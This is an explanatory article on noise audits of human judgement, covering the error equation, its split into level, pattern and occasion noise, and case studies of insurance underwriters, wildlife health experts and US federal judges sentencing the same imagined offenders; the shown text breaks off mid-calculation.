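# Noise audits of human judgement: pattern noise, occasion noise and what they mean for training data

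## What bias, level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise are

A noise audit is a study in which several people judge the same cases independently, to measure how much their judgements differ. An insurer might send one file to several underwriters, or a court administration might ask its judges to sentence the same imagined offender. A laboratory might also give an examiner a pair of fingerprints that the examiner already ruled on a year ago. When judgements differ, a person's premium or prison term depends in part on who judged the case, and an AI model trained on those decisions learns from the disagreement too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the method in their 2021 book *Noise*, which introduced most of the current vocabulary.

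In that vocabulary, a judgement is a measurement made by a human mind. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies the idea to radiation oncologists, who have to decide where a tumour ends on a scan before they can treat it. A judge is anyone who judges a case, such as an oncologist, an underwriter, a forecaster or a magistrate. Judgement differs from arithmetic, where two competent people using the same formula must get the same answer, and from taste, where nobody minds that two film critics disagree. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that noise is "unwanted variability", chiefly among the judgements of an organisation that wants them to agree.

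In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish bias from noise by imagining teams of five friends who each take one shot at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter widely around it. A team can be both. In judgements, bias is the average error of the group and noise is the variability of the errors.

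Bias here is a number, and it need not involve prejudice or any particular quirk of thought. A psychological bias can produce either this kind of bias or noise. Wahid and colleagues point out that a mental shortcut shared by all judges pushes their average off target, while one that affects each judge differently spreads their judgements apart. One can suspect bias from a single rejected job application, but noise exists only across a set of judgements.

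### The error equation

Suppose three surveyors, A, B and C, each estimate the cost of two building repairs, in thousands of euros. Some months later, they each estimate the same repairs again without recognising them. The repairs end up costing 10 and 20, which are the true values.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 15, 13 | 8, 10 | 11, 9 | 10 |
| Case 2 | 21, 23 | 24, 22 | 17, 19 | 20 |

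The errors, each the estimate minus the true value, are +5, +3, +1 and +3 for A, −2, 0, +4 and +2 for B, and +1, −1, −3 and −1 for C. They add up to 12, so the average of the twelve errors, called the bias, is 1. As a group, the surveyors guess 1 too high. Individually, their average errors are 3 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The usual measure of overall inaccuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. The squares add up to 80, so the mean squared error is 80/12, or 6.67.

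The error equation ties these numbers together:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

The equation holds because each error is the sum of the bias and a remainder. For example, A's first error, 5, is 1 + 4. Squaring this sum gives bias² + 2 × bias × remainder + remainder². The middle term averages to zero over all twelve judgements because the bias is the average error, so the remainders add up to zero. That leaves the squared bias plus the average squared remainder. The average squared remainder is the variance of the errors, and system noise is its square root, the standard deviation. Here the mean squared error is 6.67 = 1 + 5.67, and system noise is 2.38.

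In the interview with Nesterak, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because bias and noise enter it on equal terms. If the firm discovers the bias and tells everyone to subtract 1, the mean squared error falls from 6.67 to 5.67. If it instead leaves the bias alone and brings the surveyors into perfect agreement, the mean squared error falls to 1, even though they now agree on a wrong figure. The psychologist V. Krishna Kumar's review of the book quotes its answer to the common assumption that scattered errors cancel out: "In noisy systems, errors do not cancel out. They add up." A client who budgets 15 for a job that costs 10 is not helped when another client's surveyor guesses 17 for a job that costs 20.

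This sum depends on two conditions. The first is that errors are squared, a convention that goes back to Gauss and the method of least squares. Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones and treats a guess that is 3 too high the same as one that is 3 too low. A firm that loses far more on low quotes than on high ones would want a different measure, and the components would no longer add up this way. The second condition is that the group's average error is the same on every case, as it is here (1 on both repairs). If the group had overshot repair 1 by 3 and undershot repair 2 by 1, the bias would still be 1, but the squared average errors, 9 and 1, would contribute 5 to the mean squared error, while the squared bias accounts for only 1. The remaining 4 comes from errors that all the judges make together on particular cases, so comparing the judges with one another would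 not reveal it.

Without the bills in the last column of the table, we could still calculate the noise but not the bias, because an average error requires a true value. The estimates for repair 1 average 11 and those for repair 2 average 21, and the mean squared distance from those averages is 5.67 in each row, as before. If the bills had come to 16 and 26, the bias would have been −5 and the mean squared error 30.67, with the same noise. An auditor can therefore measure noise in fields where judgements can't be checked against a true value, such as criminal sentencing.

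In a passage that C2C Digital Magazine (2023) reproduces, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error presupposes a true value. A spread of prison terms for one offender is a measurable disagreement, but calling it a fault requires a different argument, for instance that people who did the same thing should get the same punishment.

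### Level, stable pattern and occasion

The surveyors' disagreement has three sources, and the table is just large enough to pull them apart.

Level noise is variation among judges in their average judgement. Over the four estimates, surveyor A averages 18, B 16 and C 14. All three saw the same repairs, so these differences come from the surveyors. Their averages deviate from the common average of 16 by +2, 0 and −2, and the squares of these deviations average 2.67.

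If level were the whole story, A would sit 2 above the group on each repair, B on the group average and C 2 below it. The surveyors do something else, and B most of all:

| Average of a judge's two estimates | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: actual | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 1: expected from level alone | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Case 1: difference | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Case 2: actual | 22 | 23 | 18 |
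| Case 2: expected from level alone | 23 | 21 | 19 |
| Case 2: difference | −1 | +2 | −1 |

B estimated low on the small job and high on the large one both times, though B's estimates are neither high nor low overall. The six differences are stable pattern noise, and their squares (1, 4, 1, 1, 4, 1) average 2.

Occasion noise is what remains when a judge contradicts himself. Every pair of estimates in the table differs by 2, so each estimate lies 1 away from the midpoint of its pair, and the variance is 1. Stable pattern noise and occasion noise together make up pattern noise, with a variance of 3. The full split is

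system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

or 5.67 = 2.67 + 2 + 1. Any estimate in the table can be rebuilt from the parts. A's first guess on repair 1 was 15: the group average of 11, plus 2 for A's level, plus 1 for A's reaction to that repair, plus 1 for the day.

| Part of the error | Squared size | Share of mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.00 | 15% |
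| Level noise | 2.67 | 40% |
| Stable pattern noise | 2.00 | 30% |
| Occasion noise | 1.00 | 15% |
| Total | 6.67 | 100% |

The square of system noise is the sum of the squares of its components. The standard deviations themselves (1.63 for level noise, 1.41 for stable pattern noise and 1 for occasion noise) sum to about 4, well above the system noise of 2.38.

Performance reviews contain all three kinds of noise. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a rating relates to how the employee performed. The rest comes from how generous or strict the rater is (level noise), the rater's mood that day (occasion noise) and how the rater responds to that particular employee (pattern noise).

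The word "noise" suggests randomness, which fits occasion noise but is misleading for level noise and pattern noise. Two judges who each follow a fixed rule still produce noise if their rules differ, a point that *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* takes from Gilhooly and Sleeman. B, for example, may have spent years on small jobs and know how cheaply a good builder does them. Terminology is unsettled for this reason, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) counts any lasting tendency of a judge as bias and uses "noise" only for occasion noise.

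### What each design can measure

An auditor rarely has the whole table. If the firm had asked about repair 1 only, and only once, it would have the estimates 15, 8 and 11, with a variance of 8.22. That variance is the system noise for one case on one day, and the firm could not separate it into level, pattern and occasion noise using only these three numbers. B would also look like the firm's low estimator, which is false.

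Adding repair 2, still in a single round, brings in 21, 24 and 17. The averages are now 18, 16 and 14, and level noise is 2.67, as it should be. The remaining 5.56 is pattern noise, but the auditor cannot tell how much of it would recur if the surveyors looked again. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), a review of the statistical framework behind this arithmetic, explains that with one observation for each combination of judge and case, the interaction between them is confounded with the residual error. Only repeated judgements can separate the two. The surveyors' second round alone gives the same level noise but a pattern variance of just 0.22. With the same people and the same repairs, one audit would have reported pattern noise twice the size of level noise, and the other would have reported almost none.

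Such swings come from small numbers, and Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of these variances the "Achilles heel" of the whole approach. The table's figures are population variances, which describe only these twelve estimates. If the three surveyors are a sample from a larger staff, and the two repairs a sample from a larger workload, the standard method is to set each observed average square equal to its theoretical expected value and solve for the unknown variances. For the same twelve estimates, this gives 1 for level noise, 5 for stable pattern noise and 2 for occasion noise. The largest component is now stable pattern noise instead of level noise, but three judges and two cases are too few to rank the components reliably.

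Even very large data sets can lack repeated judgements. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues studied 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders, scored from 1 to 7 by 6,014 reviewers. They measured how far each score lay from the application's average score. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1 percent of the variation in these distances, the application for 24.1 percent and the unexplained residual for 55.2 percent.

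Hesselberg and colleagues used distances that ignore direction, so a consistently harsh reviewer can look the same as an erratic one. The 3.1 percent is therefore not a measure of level noise in the surveyors' sense. The residual is even harder to interpret because it includes both a reviewer's lasting preference for one sort of proposal and the effect of a bad afternoon. No reviewer scored the same application twice, so more data of the same kind would not separate the two.

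### Older names for the same quantities

Psychologists had been including error terms in their measurements of people for well over a century before *Noise*. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea that an observed score is a true score plus the effect of uncontrolled influences to Gustav Fechner's work on perception in 1860 and Hermann Ebbinghaus's on memory in 1885. Psychologists used this idea to define a test as reliable to the extent that differences in scores come from differences between the people who take it. This approach became known as classical test theory, and it combined all sources of error in a single term.

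A pupil's essay mark depends on the question set, the marker and the day, and a school that wants more accurate marks needs to know which of these causes the error. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, with Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser, set out a theory of separate error sources in a 1963 article. The three published a monograph with Harinder Nanda in 1972. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, report that most researchers date generalizability theory from that book, though the research behind it was done mainly in the 1960s. The method estimates a variance for each source and for each interaction between sources, using the analysis of variance, a standard technique for dividing up variation.

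*Generalizability Theory*, by the measurement specialist Robert Brennan (1992), shows the similarity with an invented example in which several raters each mark several essays by every pupil. The school wants to measure the variance between pupils, which is 0.25. Raters differ in average stringency by a variance of 0.02, which is level noise. They also rank the pupils differently, with a variance of 0.04 that corresponds to pattern noise. The essay questions add much more error, with a variance of 0.06 from differences in difficulty and 0.15 because different questions suit different pupils. A further 0.12 is residual. With one question and one rater, the error variance is 0.39, the sum of every component except the variance between pupils. With three questions and two raters it drops to 0.12. Because the questions add more error than the raters, the school should spend money on more questions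 before more raters.

Brennan also separates two uses of a score, which the error equation does not distinguish. If the school compares each pupil with a fixed pass mark, every source of error counts. If it only wants to rank the pupils, and the same raters mark all of them, a harsh rater lowers every pupil's score equally, so stringency doesn't affect the ranking. Neither does the difficulty of the questions. In the example, the error variance is 0.09 for ranking instead of 0.12. How much harm level noise does therefore depends on what people use the judgements for.

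Unlike the newer vocabulary, the older generalizability theory has no term for bias in the sense of the error equation. It defines the right score for a person as the average over all the raters and questions that the investigator would accept, so an error that every rater shares becomes part of the right score. If the surveyors and occasions in the surveyors' table were the whole pool, the right score for repair 1 would be 11, not 10.

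### The complaint that the concepts are old

Sunstein said in an interview that he and his co-authors thought they had "discovered a new continent". In *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2021) compared Sunstein to Columbus, who landed in a country already full of people. Gelman noted that the book's index lists neither W. Edwards Deming, who taught manufacturers to control variation, nor Fischer Black, who wrote about noise in financial markets. He said his reaction rested on the book's title, one technical error and that interview, and he allowed that a readable book on a neglected subject could be a service. His post is evidence about the claim of novelty but not about the quality of the rest of the book.

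The objection carries more weight from people who had been running something close to noise audits for decades. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, work in a tradition that Kenneth Hammond began in 1955, building on the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Researchers in this tradition take many judgements by one person and fit an equation that predicts them from the facts of each case. The predictable part is that person's judgement policy, and the scatter around it is inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues equate policy with stable pattern noise and inconsistency with occasion noise.

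The match is rough, because the predictable part of one surveyor's estimates includes the fact that bigger repairs cost more, which all surveyors recognise and which is not noise. The scatter also includes any real habit that the fitted equation is too simple to capture. But the studies leave little doubt about which came first. In 1978 Roose and Doherty had 42 academics assign salaries to 175 anonymous faculty profiles, 25 of which appeared twice to check each academic's consistency. In 2005 the American agency that fines trucking companies was worried that identical violations drew different fines in different regions, so it had its investigators set fines independently for a common set of cases.

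In his reply to the commentary, Kahneman (2022) did not contest the history and took full responsibility for the omission. He had spent months on a chapter about Brunswik's and Hammond's model, but cut it because he could not make it both precise and readable for the general public. He also granted that what the book calls pattern noise is part of what Hammond's followers call policy. A defender can add that the older work had not reached the people who run organisations. In an example from the book that Nesterak raised in the interview, executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual difference was about 55 percent. Kumar correctly credits the book with going beyond classical test theory, but generalizability theory had already done so by 1963.

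The political scientist Erik Gahner Larsen, in a review also titled *Noise*, objects that the book avoids the established word "reliability" and divides system noise into three components in one place and two in another. The two divisions are consistent because pattern noise contains occasion noise. Level plus pattern (2.67 + 3) and level plus stable pattern plus occasion (2.67 + 2 + 1) both equal 5.67. However, "pattern noise" sometimes means the whole and sometimes only the stable part. Hesselberg and colleagues list level, pattern and occasion noise as three separate things, while Wahid and colleagues treat occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise. A reader comparing "pattern noise" figures from two studies has to check which meaning each study uses.

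Larsen also objects that the definition is broad enough to cover any difference. The book cites countries' varied responses to COVID-19 as evidence of noise, which he thinks is a poor example. Countries do not share an employer, and nobody had agreed that their policies should match. Sundh and colleagues similarly call "undesirable" variability both restrictive and ambiguous, since whether it is undesirable depends on the observer. Gelman prefers the word "variation" and notes that voters given the same facts choose different candidates without anyone calling it a flaw.

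Doherty and colleagues raise the same concern about organisations, where differences in policy often reflect honest differences of opinion that deserve examination. Kahneman answered that the definition applies to systems in which individuals speak for the organisation and should speak with a single voice. B's habit of pricing small jobs low is therefore noise if the firm promises its clients one price regardless of which surveyor comes. If the firm sends three surveyors because they have worked on different kinds of building, the same variance is part of what the client is paying for. The variance is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the differences are noise.

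## Insurance underwriters and claims adjusters pricing the same files

Few jobs fit Kahneman's "single voice" condition better than insurance underwriting and claims adjusting. An insurance company wants the same price for the same risk, but which underwriter sets a customer's premium, or which adjuster estimates the cost of a claim, is largely a matter of chance.

Kahneman traced his interest in noise to an experiment at an insurance company. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said the company wrote the cases. They were routine for specialists but involved large sums, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. About fifty underwriters read a case and put a dollar value on it. The company also tested its claims adjusters.

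Kahneman asked the company's executives to guess how far apart two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums for the same file would be, as a percentage of the two premiums' average. Most guessed around 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent among underwriters and 43 percent among claims adjusters, according to *How noisy is your company?* (2021), strategy+business' review of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book. The three also asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they would expect in expert judgements. The median answer and the most frequent answer were both 10 percent, according to a finding from the book that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib.

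Kahneman had first published results of this kind in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article with Andrew Rosenfield, Linnea Gandhi and Tom Blaser, which Jason Collins summarises in a blog post also called *Noise*. The article covered two financial services firms. At one, noise averaged 48 percent over six decisions, ranging from 34 to 62 percent. At the other, it averaged 60 percent over four decisions, ranging from 46 to 70 percent. Experienced staff did not seem any less noisy.

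### The pairwise index

These percentages are values of a pairwise index. For each pair of judges, it is

|x − y| ÷ ((x + y) / 2)

where x and y are their two judgements. If one underwriter asks for 200 dollars and another for 400, the difference is 200, the average is 300, and the index is about 67 percent. The auditor then averages the index over all possible pairs, of which there are 1,225 among fifty underwriters.

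At an index of 55 percent, the higher premium is about 1.76 times the lower one, as with quotes of 9,500 and 16,700 dollars for the same policy. The index is zero when two judges agree and reaches its maximum of 200 percent when one judge's figure is zero and the other's is positive.

The same spread in money produces a higher index on a small case than on a large one. In the surveyors' first round, both repairs had a variance of 8.22, but the index was 41 percent for the small repair and 23 percent for the large one. This is reasonable for premiums, since a 5,000-dollar error matters more on a 10,000-dollar policy than on a million-dollar one.

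The error equation uses a standard deviation, so the index has to be converted. If the judgements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent judgements is also normal, with standard deviation √2 × σ, because the variances add. The average absolute difference is √(2/π) times that, which is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. If the average difference is 55 percent of the mean premium, σ is 55/1.13, or about 49 percent of the mean. Roughly two thirds of the underwriters would then quote between 0.5 and 1.5 times the mean premium.

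This calculation treats 55 percent as an average over pairs, as the 2016 method does, but the 2021 book reports a median. In a normal distribution, half of all pairs differ by less than 0.95σ, so a median of 55 percent implies a larger standard deviation, about 58 percent of the mean.

| Index | Higher judgement ÷ lower | Standard deviation if the index is an average | Standard deviation if the index is a median |
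|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (executives' guess) | 1.11 | 9% | 10% |
| 43% (claims adjusters) | 1.55 | 38% | 45% |
| 55% (underwriters) | 1.76 | 49% | 58% |

Both conversions are rough because they divide by the mean of the whole group instead of the mean of each pair, and because a normal distribution with a spread of 49 percent would put about one premium in fifty below zero. The comparison with the executives' guess is more reliable. Mean squared error includes the square of the noise, so a spread five and a half times larger than the executives expected adds about thirty times as much error as the spread they expected.

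### Running an audit

A noise audit suits jobs in which many people routinely judge similar cases. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a web guide to the method, gives courtroom judges, insurance adjusters and radiologists as examples.

People who know the work write the cases for a noise audit, so that participants recognise them as ordinary files. Sibony described an audit at an investment firm in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. The firm's leaders wrote up one company, with its profit and loss account and cash-flow statement, and gave the file to all their analysts, who were meant to value companies by the same methods. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent.

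Managers also find the result harder to dismiss when their own firm writes the cases. In a 2021 Freakonomics interview with Kahneman, the economist Steven Levitt, who ran a consulting firm with him, said he had expected the insurer to explain the numbers away. Kahneman replied that the executives accepted them because they saw the experiment as their own.

Before anyone sees the results, the auditor asks the executives how much disagreement they expect, because managers who see the figure first can easily persuade themselves that they knew it all along. Kahneman told Cowen that nobody at the insurer had any idea of the problem.

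Each participant in a noise audit judges the files alone. Sibony illustrates why with a meeting about next year's inflation rate, where everyone drifts towards the boss's figure if the boss speaks first. Kahneman thought that a case conference, where colleagues meet to discuss one file, would be ideal for a noise audit if everyone read the material and reached a judgement beforehand. In practice, one person prepares the case and the others have that person's view to agree with. He also told Levitt about a university where one reader graded an applicant's essay on the front page and passed it to a colleague. A psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back, and the staff said they used to do that, but "there was so much disagreement".

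The auditor computes the index for each case, compares it with the executives' guesses and tries to estimate what the disagreement costs. Kahneman suggested asking what a bias of the same size would cost. By the error equation, underwriters who are right on average but have a spread of 49 percent produce the same mean squared error as underwriters who all overcharge by exactly 49 percent, a problem a company would be unlikely to ignore.

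An underwriter who quotes too high loses the customer, and one who quotes too low takes on risk that the premium doesn't cover. An adjuster who sets a claim too high overpays, and one who sets it too low risks a lawsuit. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Kahneman told Levitt that the company thought noise was costing it "probably over a billion dollars a year". Neither figure comes with a published calculation.

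### Decision hygiene and simple scoring rules

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call their advice for reducing noise "decision hygiene". Sibony compared it to washing your hands, because you never find out which disease you avoided. A manager can look for a bias and correct it, but has to reduce noise without knowing which errors this prevents.

The main recommendation is to divide a large judgement into parts, assess each one separately, and delay the overall verdict until every part has been assessed. An underwriter looking at fraud risk might rate a firm's internal controls, claims history and exposure before thinking about a premium. Kahneman argues that people reach a conclusion early, on little evidence, and then look for information that supports it. He told Cowen that the result is more often noise than bias, because different people form different first impressions.

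A firm can also pick better judges, average several independent judgements, or appoint an observer to watch a group's discussion for signs of bias. Another option is to replace absolute ratings with relative ones. "Outstanding" means different things to different managers, but two managers who know Julia and Claudia will probably agree about which of them handles clients better. Relative ratings remove much of the level noise, because a generous manager and a strict one can produce the same ranking. Sibony added that reducing noise is not always worth the cost, though he thought it probably was when a company decides how much to bid for another.

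A firm can also take the final judgement away from individuals. The 2016 article proposed a "reasoned rule", which Collins sets out for loan applications:

1. Choose six to eight distinct variables that clearly relate to the outcome, such as assets, revenues and liabilities.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each variable over a set of past cases, such as last year's applications.
3. For each case, turn each variable into a standard score: its value minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Liabilities count negatively.
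4. Average the standard scores to get a summary score.
5. Rank the cases by summary score and attach an action to each range, for instance a discount for the top 10 percent and a refusal for the bottom 30 percent.

If past applicants had average revenues of $2 million with a standard deviation of $500,000, a new applicant with revenues of $2.75 million gets a standard score of +1.5. If the applicant also scores +0.5 for assets and −0.8 for liabilities, the average of the three scores is +0.4, regardless of which loan officer calculates it or on what day.

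The rule gives every variable the same weight, so it needs no data on which loans went bad. Collins points to the psychologist Robyn Dawes's work on such crude formulas, which can outperform human judgement. A company with more data could fit the weights to outcomes or to its own staff's past decisions. Collins suspects that most lenders already use something more sophisticated.

The rule removes all system noise but doesn't guarantee accuracy. If it gives revenue too much weight, it repeats that mistake on every application, and the lender finds out only as the loans are repaid or not. Sibony raised the same concern about algorithms that learn from biased human judgements and concluded that firms should check algorithms for bias instead of rejecting them.

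In 2005 the American trucking regulator developed a common formula in a different way. Its investigators independently set fines for the same violations, and facilitators fitted an equation to each investigator's answers, as Doherty and colleagues describe. The facilitators then showed the investigators how much they disagreed and which criteria, such as culpability or past conduct, each had weighted more heavily. The investigators were surprised by both. Over several rounds and a field test, they agreed on a single model, which the agency distributed to all of them on laptops. The reasoned rule gives every criterion equal weight, whereas the regulator's staff debated the weights until they agreed. Debate takes longer, but it addresses the worry that stable pattern noise may contain honest differences of opinion.

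Kling sees a tension in the book's advice to hire open-minded people with good judgement and also bind them with tight rules, because the rules may drive such people away or stop them using their judgement. He also argues, following the quality-control tradition in manufacturing, that a lender would gain more from better data on borrowers than from training its underwriters. He concludes that if reducing noise means asking people to behave more like machines, computers have the advantage.

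It is unclear how much the advice helped the insurer. Levitt recalled that the company changed its decision process with relatively little effort and got rid of "a large chunk of the noise". Kahneman said more cautiously that it had implemented some ideas. Neither cited a second audit.

### How far the insurance figures can be trusted

The firms are anonymous and the data are unpublished, so nobody outside can recalculate the results. The reported figures also vary. In 2018 Kahneman gave 50 percent for underwriters and about 58 percent for claims staff. In the 2021 interview he gave roughly 50 percent for both, while the book gives 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for claims staff. Rounding may explain the difference for underwriters. For claims staff, one figure could be an average and another a median, or Kahneman may have misremembered. All the versions are several times the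 10 percent that executives expected, but they disagree about which job was noisier.

The cases were also invented, and a file written for an experiment is probably more complete than most real ones, so the audit could understate the noise that customers meet. It could also overstate it, because the participants priced files alone. In a real office an underwriter might see last year's premium, ask a colleague, or change a quote after the customer objects, and any of these would bring prices closer together.

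The index combines level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise in one percentage, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. If some underwriters are consistently stricter or more lenient than others, an insurer could largely solve the problem by telling each of them how they compare with the rest. This feedback would help little if they disagree about which clients are risky. Telling the two situations apart requires each person to judge several cases, as it did with the surveyors.

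An older study in the same industry had more data. In 1976, Roose and Doherty had 16 insurance agency managers evaluate job candidates from 200 profiles, each with 66 pieces of information. They fitted an equation to each manager's judgements and tested it on other profiles. The correlation between equation and manager ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so some managers followed a consistent policy much more closely than others, a difference that a pairwise index would not have shown.

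The index also leaves out how much the cases differ. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), an audit, separated the variation in ratings due to judges from the variation due to the work they rated, and found that judges mattered more than the work. Gender and global affiliation explained little of the ratings, while differences between judges were large and often came from the weight each gave to different qualities. The audit's conclusion was that how much noise matters depends on its size relative to the real variation in quality.

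The effect of a 55 percent difference between underwriters also depends on how widely the right premiums vary. If the right premiums run from 10,000 dollars to 10 million, underwriters can still tell small risks from large ones. If they all fall between 90,000 and 110,000 dollars, the price mostly depends on who handled the file. Kahneman told Cowen that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" as assessors of risk. That would be true of the second set of policies but not the first, although the index is the same for both.

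Published work on a related trade at least points the same way. Investors who buy other people's life insurance policies rely on medical underwriters to estimate how long the insured person will live. *Dating Death* (Xu, 2019) found that these underwriters rarely agree, which leads to different valuations. However, they use different evaluation processes, so part of the disagreement comes from their methods, not from differences between colleagues who should be interchangeable.

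### Seven experts and a kingfisher

One audit with published figures comes from a conservation programme. The sihek, or Guam kingfisher, has survived only in captivity since about 1988. The programme planned to fly 20 young birds to Palmyra Atoll, south of Hawaii, where they might bring in a disease or catch one. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, asked seven wildlife health experts to judge the risk from seven pathogens under three levels of biosecurity.

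The experts estimated the chance that a bird would arrive infected and the number of extra deaths in the first year. For some pathogens they also estimated the chance of an outbreak in other species and the chance that the disease would become established on the atoll. For each quantity, each expert gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. All seven had the same summary of the evidence. After the first round they saw one another's anonymized estimates, discussed them in online meetings, and could then revise their own.

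Ewen and colleagues applied the pairwise index from the 2021 book to the experts' best guesses. The average for each pathogen ranged from 94 to 151 percent, well above the insurers' figures. In the second round, noise rose on nine of 20 quantities, fell on seven and stayed the same on four, with an average increase of 4.79 percentage points.

| Quantity | Noise before discussion | Noise after discussion |
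|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths from West Nile virus | 69.0% | 120.0% |
| Extra deaths from avipoxvirus | 64.8% | 94.7% |
| Extra deaths from *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a fungus | 64.8% | 93.3% |
| Chance of a West Nile virus infection on arrival | 120.5% | 120.5% |
| Extra deaths from *Chlamydophila psittaci*, a bacterium | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| Chance of an avipoxvirus outbreak in other species | 121.3% | 106.8% |

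The first three rows are the quantities on which the experts agreed most closely before they talked. They account for all of the average increase in noise; across the other 17 quantities, noise fell by just under one point. With only seven experts, one person can produce a jump of this size. If all seven expected three extra deaths and one expert then lowered their estimate to one, that expert would differ by 100 percent from each of the other six. Six of the 21 pairs would go from zero to 100 percent, which would raise the index from zero to 29 percent. The audit is therefore better evidence that discussion failed to reduce noise than that it increased it.

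Ewen and colleagues think the experts had different mental models of how the diseases would behave, and that these differences persisted after the discussion, which would have cleared up misunderstandings about wording. The researchers had not been able to train the experts beforehand, which may have added noise, at least in the first round. The trucking investigators also started far apart, but they had to agree on one formula, whereas the kingfisher experts could keep their own views.

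Ewen and colleagues compare the noise they found with the 40 to 60 percent that executives had found intolerable in financial judgements. The comparison is doubtful for probabilities, because the index depends on which outcome the question asks about. Two experts who put the chance of infection at 1 and 5 percent differ by 133 percent on the index. If asked instead for the chance that the birds arrive healthy, they would answer 99 and 95 percent, and the index would be about 4 percent.

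The programme consulted seven experts because nobody knew how the birds would fare on the atoll, so it also had reason to want some disagreement. Ewen and colleagues accept that some noise is desirable when the aim is to capture a range of views, and they averaged the experts' probability distributions instead of pressing for consensus. On the pooled estimates, full biosecurity cut the predicted risk from West Nile virus by 65 percent but the risk from *Aspergillus fumigatus* by only 11 percent. All of these predictions remained very uncertain, and the programme decided to go ahead with the release.

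## Federal judges sentencing the same sixteen imagined offenders

Unlike the insurers' single percentages, the figures published from an older audit of American federal judges are detailed enough to separate level noise from pattern noise. Between September and November 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges at their courthouses and asked them to sentence the same sixteen imagined offenders. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analyses the sentences that 208 of these judges chose.

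At the time, a federal judge could pick almost any sentence below a high legal maximum, and higher courts rarely interfered. Congress was considering whether to create a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and a Department of Justice programme paid for the survey so that the commission would know how much judges disagreed.

### Seven facts on a card

A card described each case with seven facts, each with two possible values. The last column of the table shows how many months each value added to or took off the average prison term.

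| Fact | Value that lowered the term | Value that raised the term | Effect in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Fraud | Bank robbery | ±33 |
| Record | No arrests | 12 arrests, 4 convictions | ±21 |
| Weapon (robberies only) | No weapon | Weapon and an injured victim | ±16.4 |
| Criminal organisation (frauds only) | Not a member | Member | ±14.6 |
| Amount | Under $1,000 | Over $100,000 | ±11.4 |
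| Role | Accomplice | Principal | ±9 |
| Age | 18–24 | 35–64 | ±6.8 |
| Conviction | Guilty plea | Trial | ±3 |

Seven facts with two values each describe 128 different offenders, too many for a ninety-minute interview, so the researchers chose a balanced set of sixteen. Eight were robbers and eight were fraudsters, each group had as many young offenders as old ones, and the other facts were balanced in the same way. Because the two groups were otherwise the same on average, the difference between their average prison terms reflects the crime.

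Judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision outside prison and a fine. Because parole often shortened sentences, the interviewers asked how long the offender should actually serve. The average prison term across the sixteen cases was 84 months. One card described a young man with no criminal record who pleaded guilty to a robbery. He had followed others' lead and taken less than $1,000, and the robbery involved a weapon and an injured victim. Adding the effects of these details to the average gives a typical sentence of 82 months for him (84 + 33 − 6.8 − 21 − 9 − 3 − 11.4 + 16.4).

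### The noise in years

Clancy and colleagues split the variation in the 3,328 prison terms (208 judges times sixteen cases) into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 49,735 | 15 | 3,316 |
| Differences between judges' averages | 21% | 23,916 | 207 | 115.5 |
| Interaction | 34% | 37,985 | 3,105 | 12.2 |

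The sums of squares are in squared years. The degrees of freedom count the independent comparisons behind each row, which number 15 for the sixteen cases, 207 for the 208 judges, and 15 × 207 for the interaction. Each mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom.

The whole 34 percent in the interaction row is disagreement among judges. The article describes the row as a mixture of noise, where judges respond differently to the same facts, and effects common to all judges, where one fact changes the effect of another. For instance, a guilty plea shortened the average term for accomplices but not for principals. But the row for cases uses all 15 independent comparisons that sixteen cases allow, so it already includes every effect of the second kind.

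The mean squares convert into years with the method that gave the surveyors' variances. The interaction mean square estimates the pattern variance directly, so pattern noise is √12.2, or about 3.5 years. The judges' averages differ for two reasons. Some judges are harsher, and sixteen cases are too few for each judge's particular reactions to cancel out completely. The expected mean square for judges is therefore sixteen times the level variance plus the pattern variance:

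level noise² = (115.5 − 12.2) / 16 = 6.5

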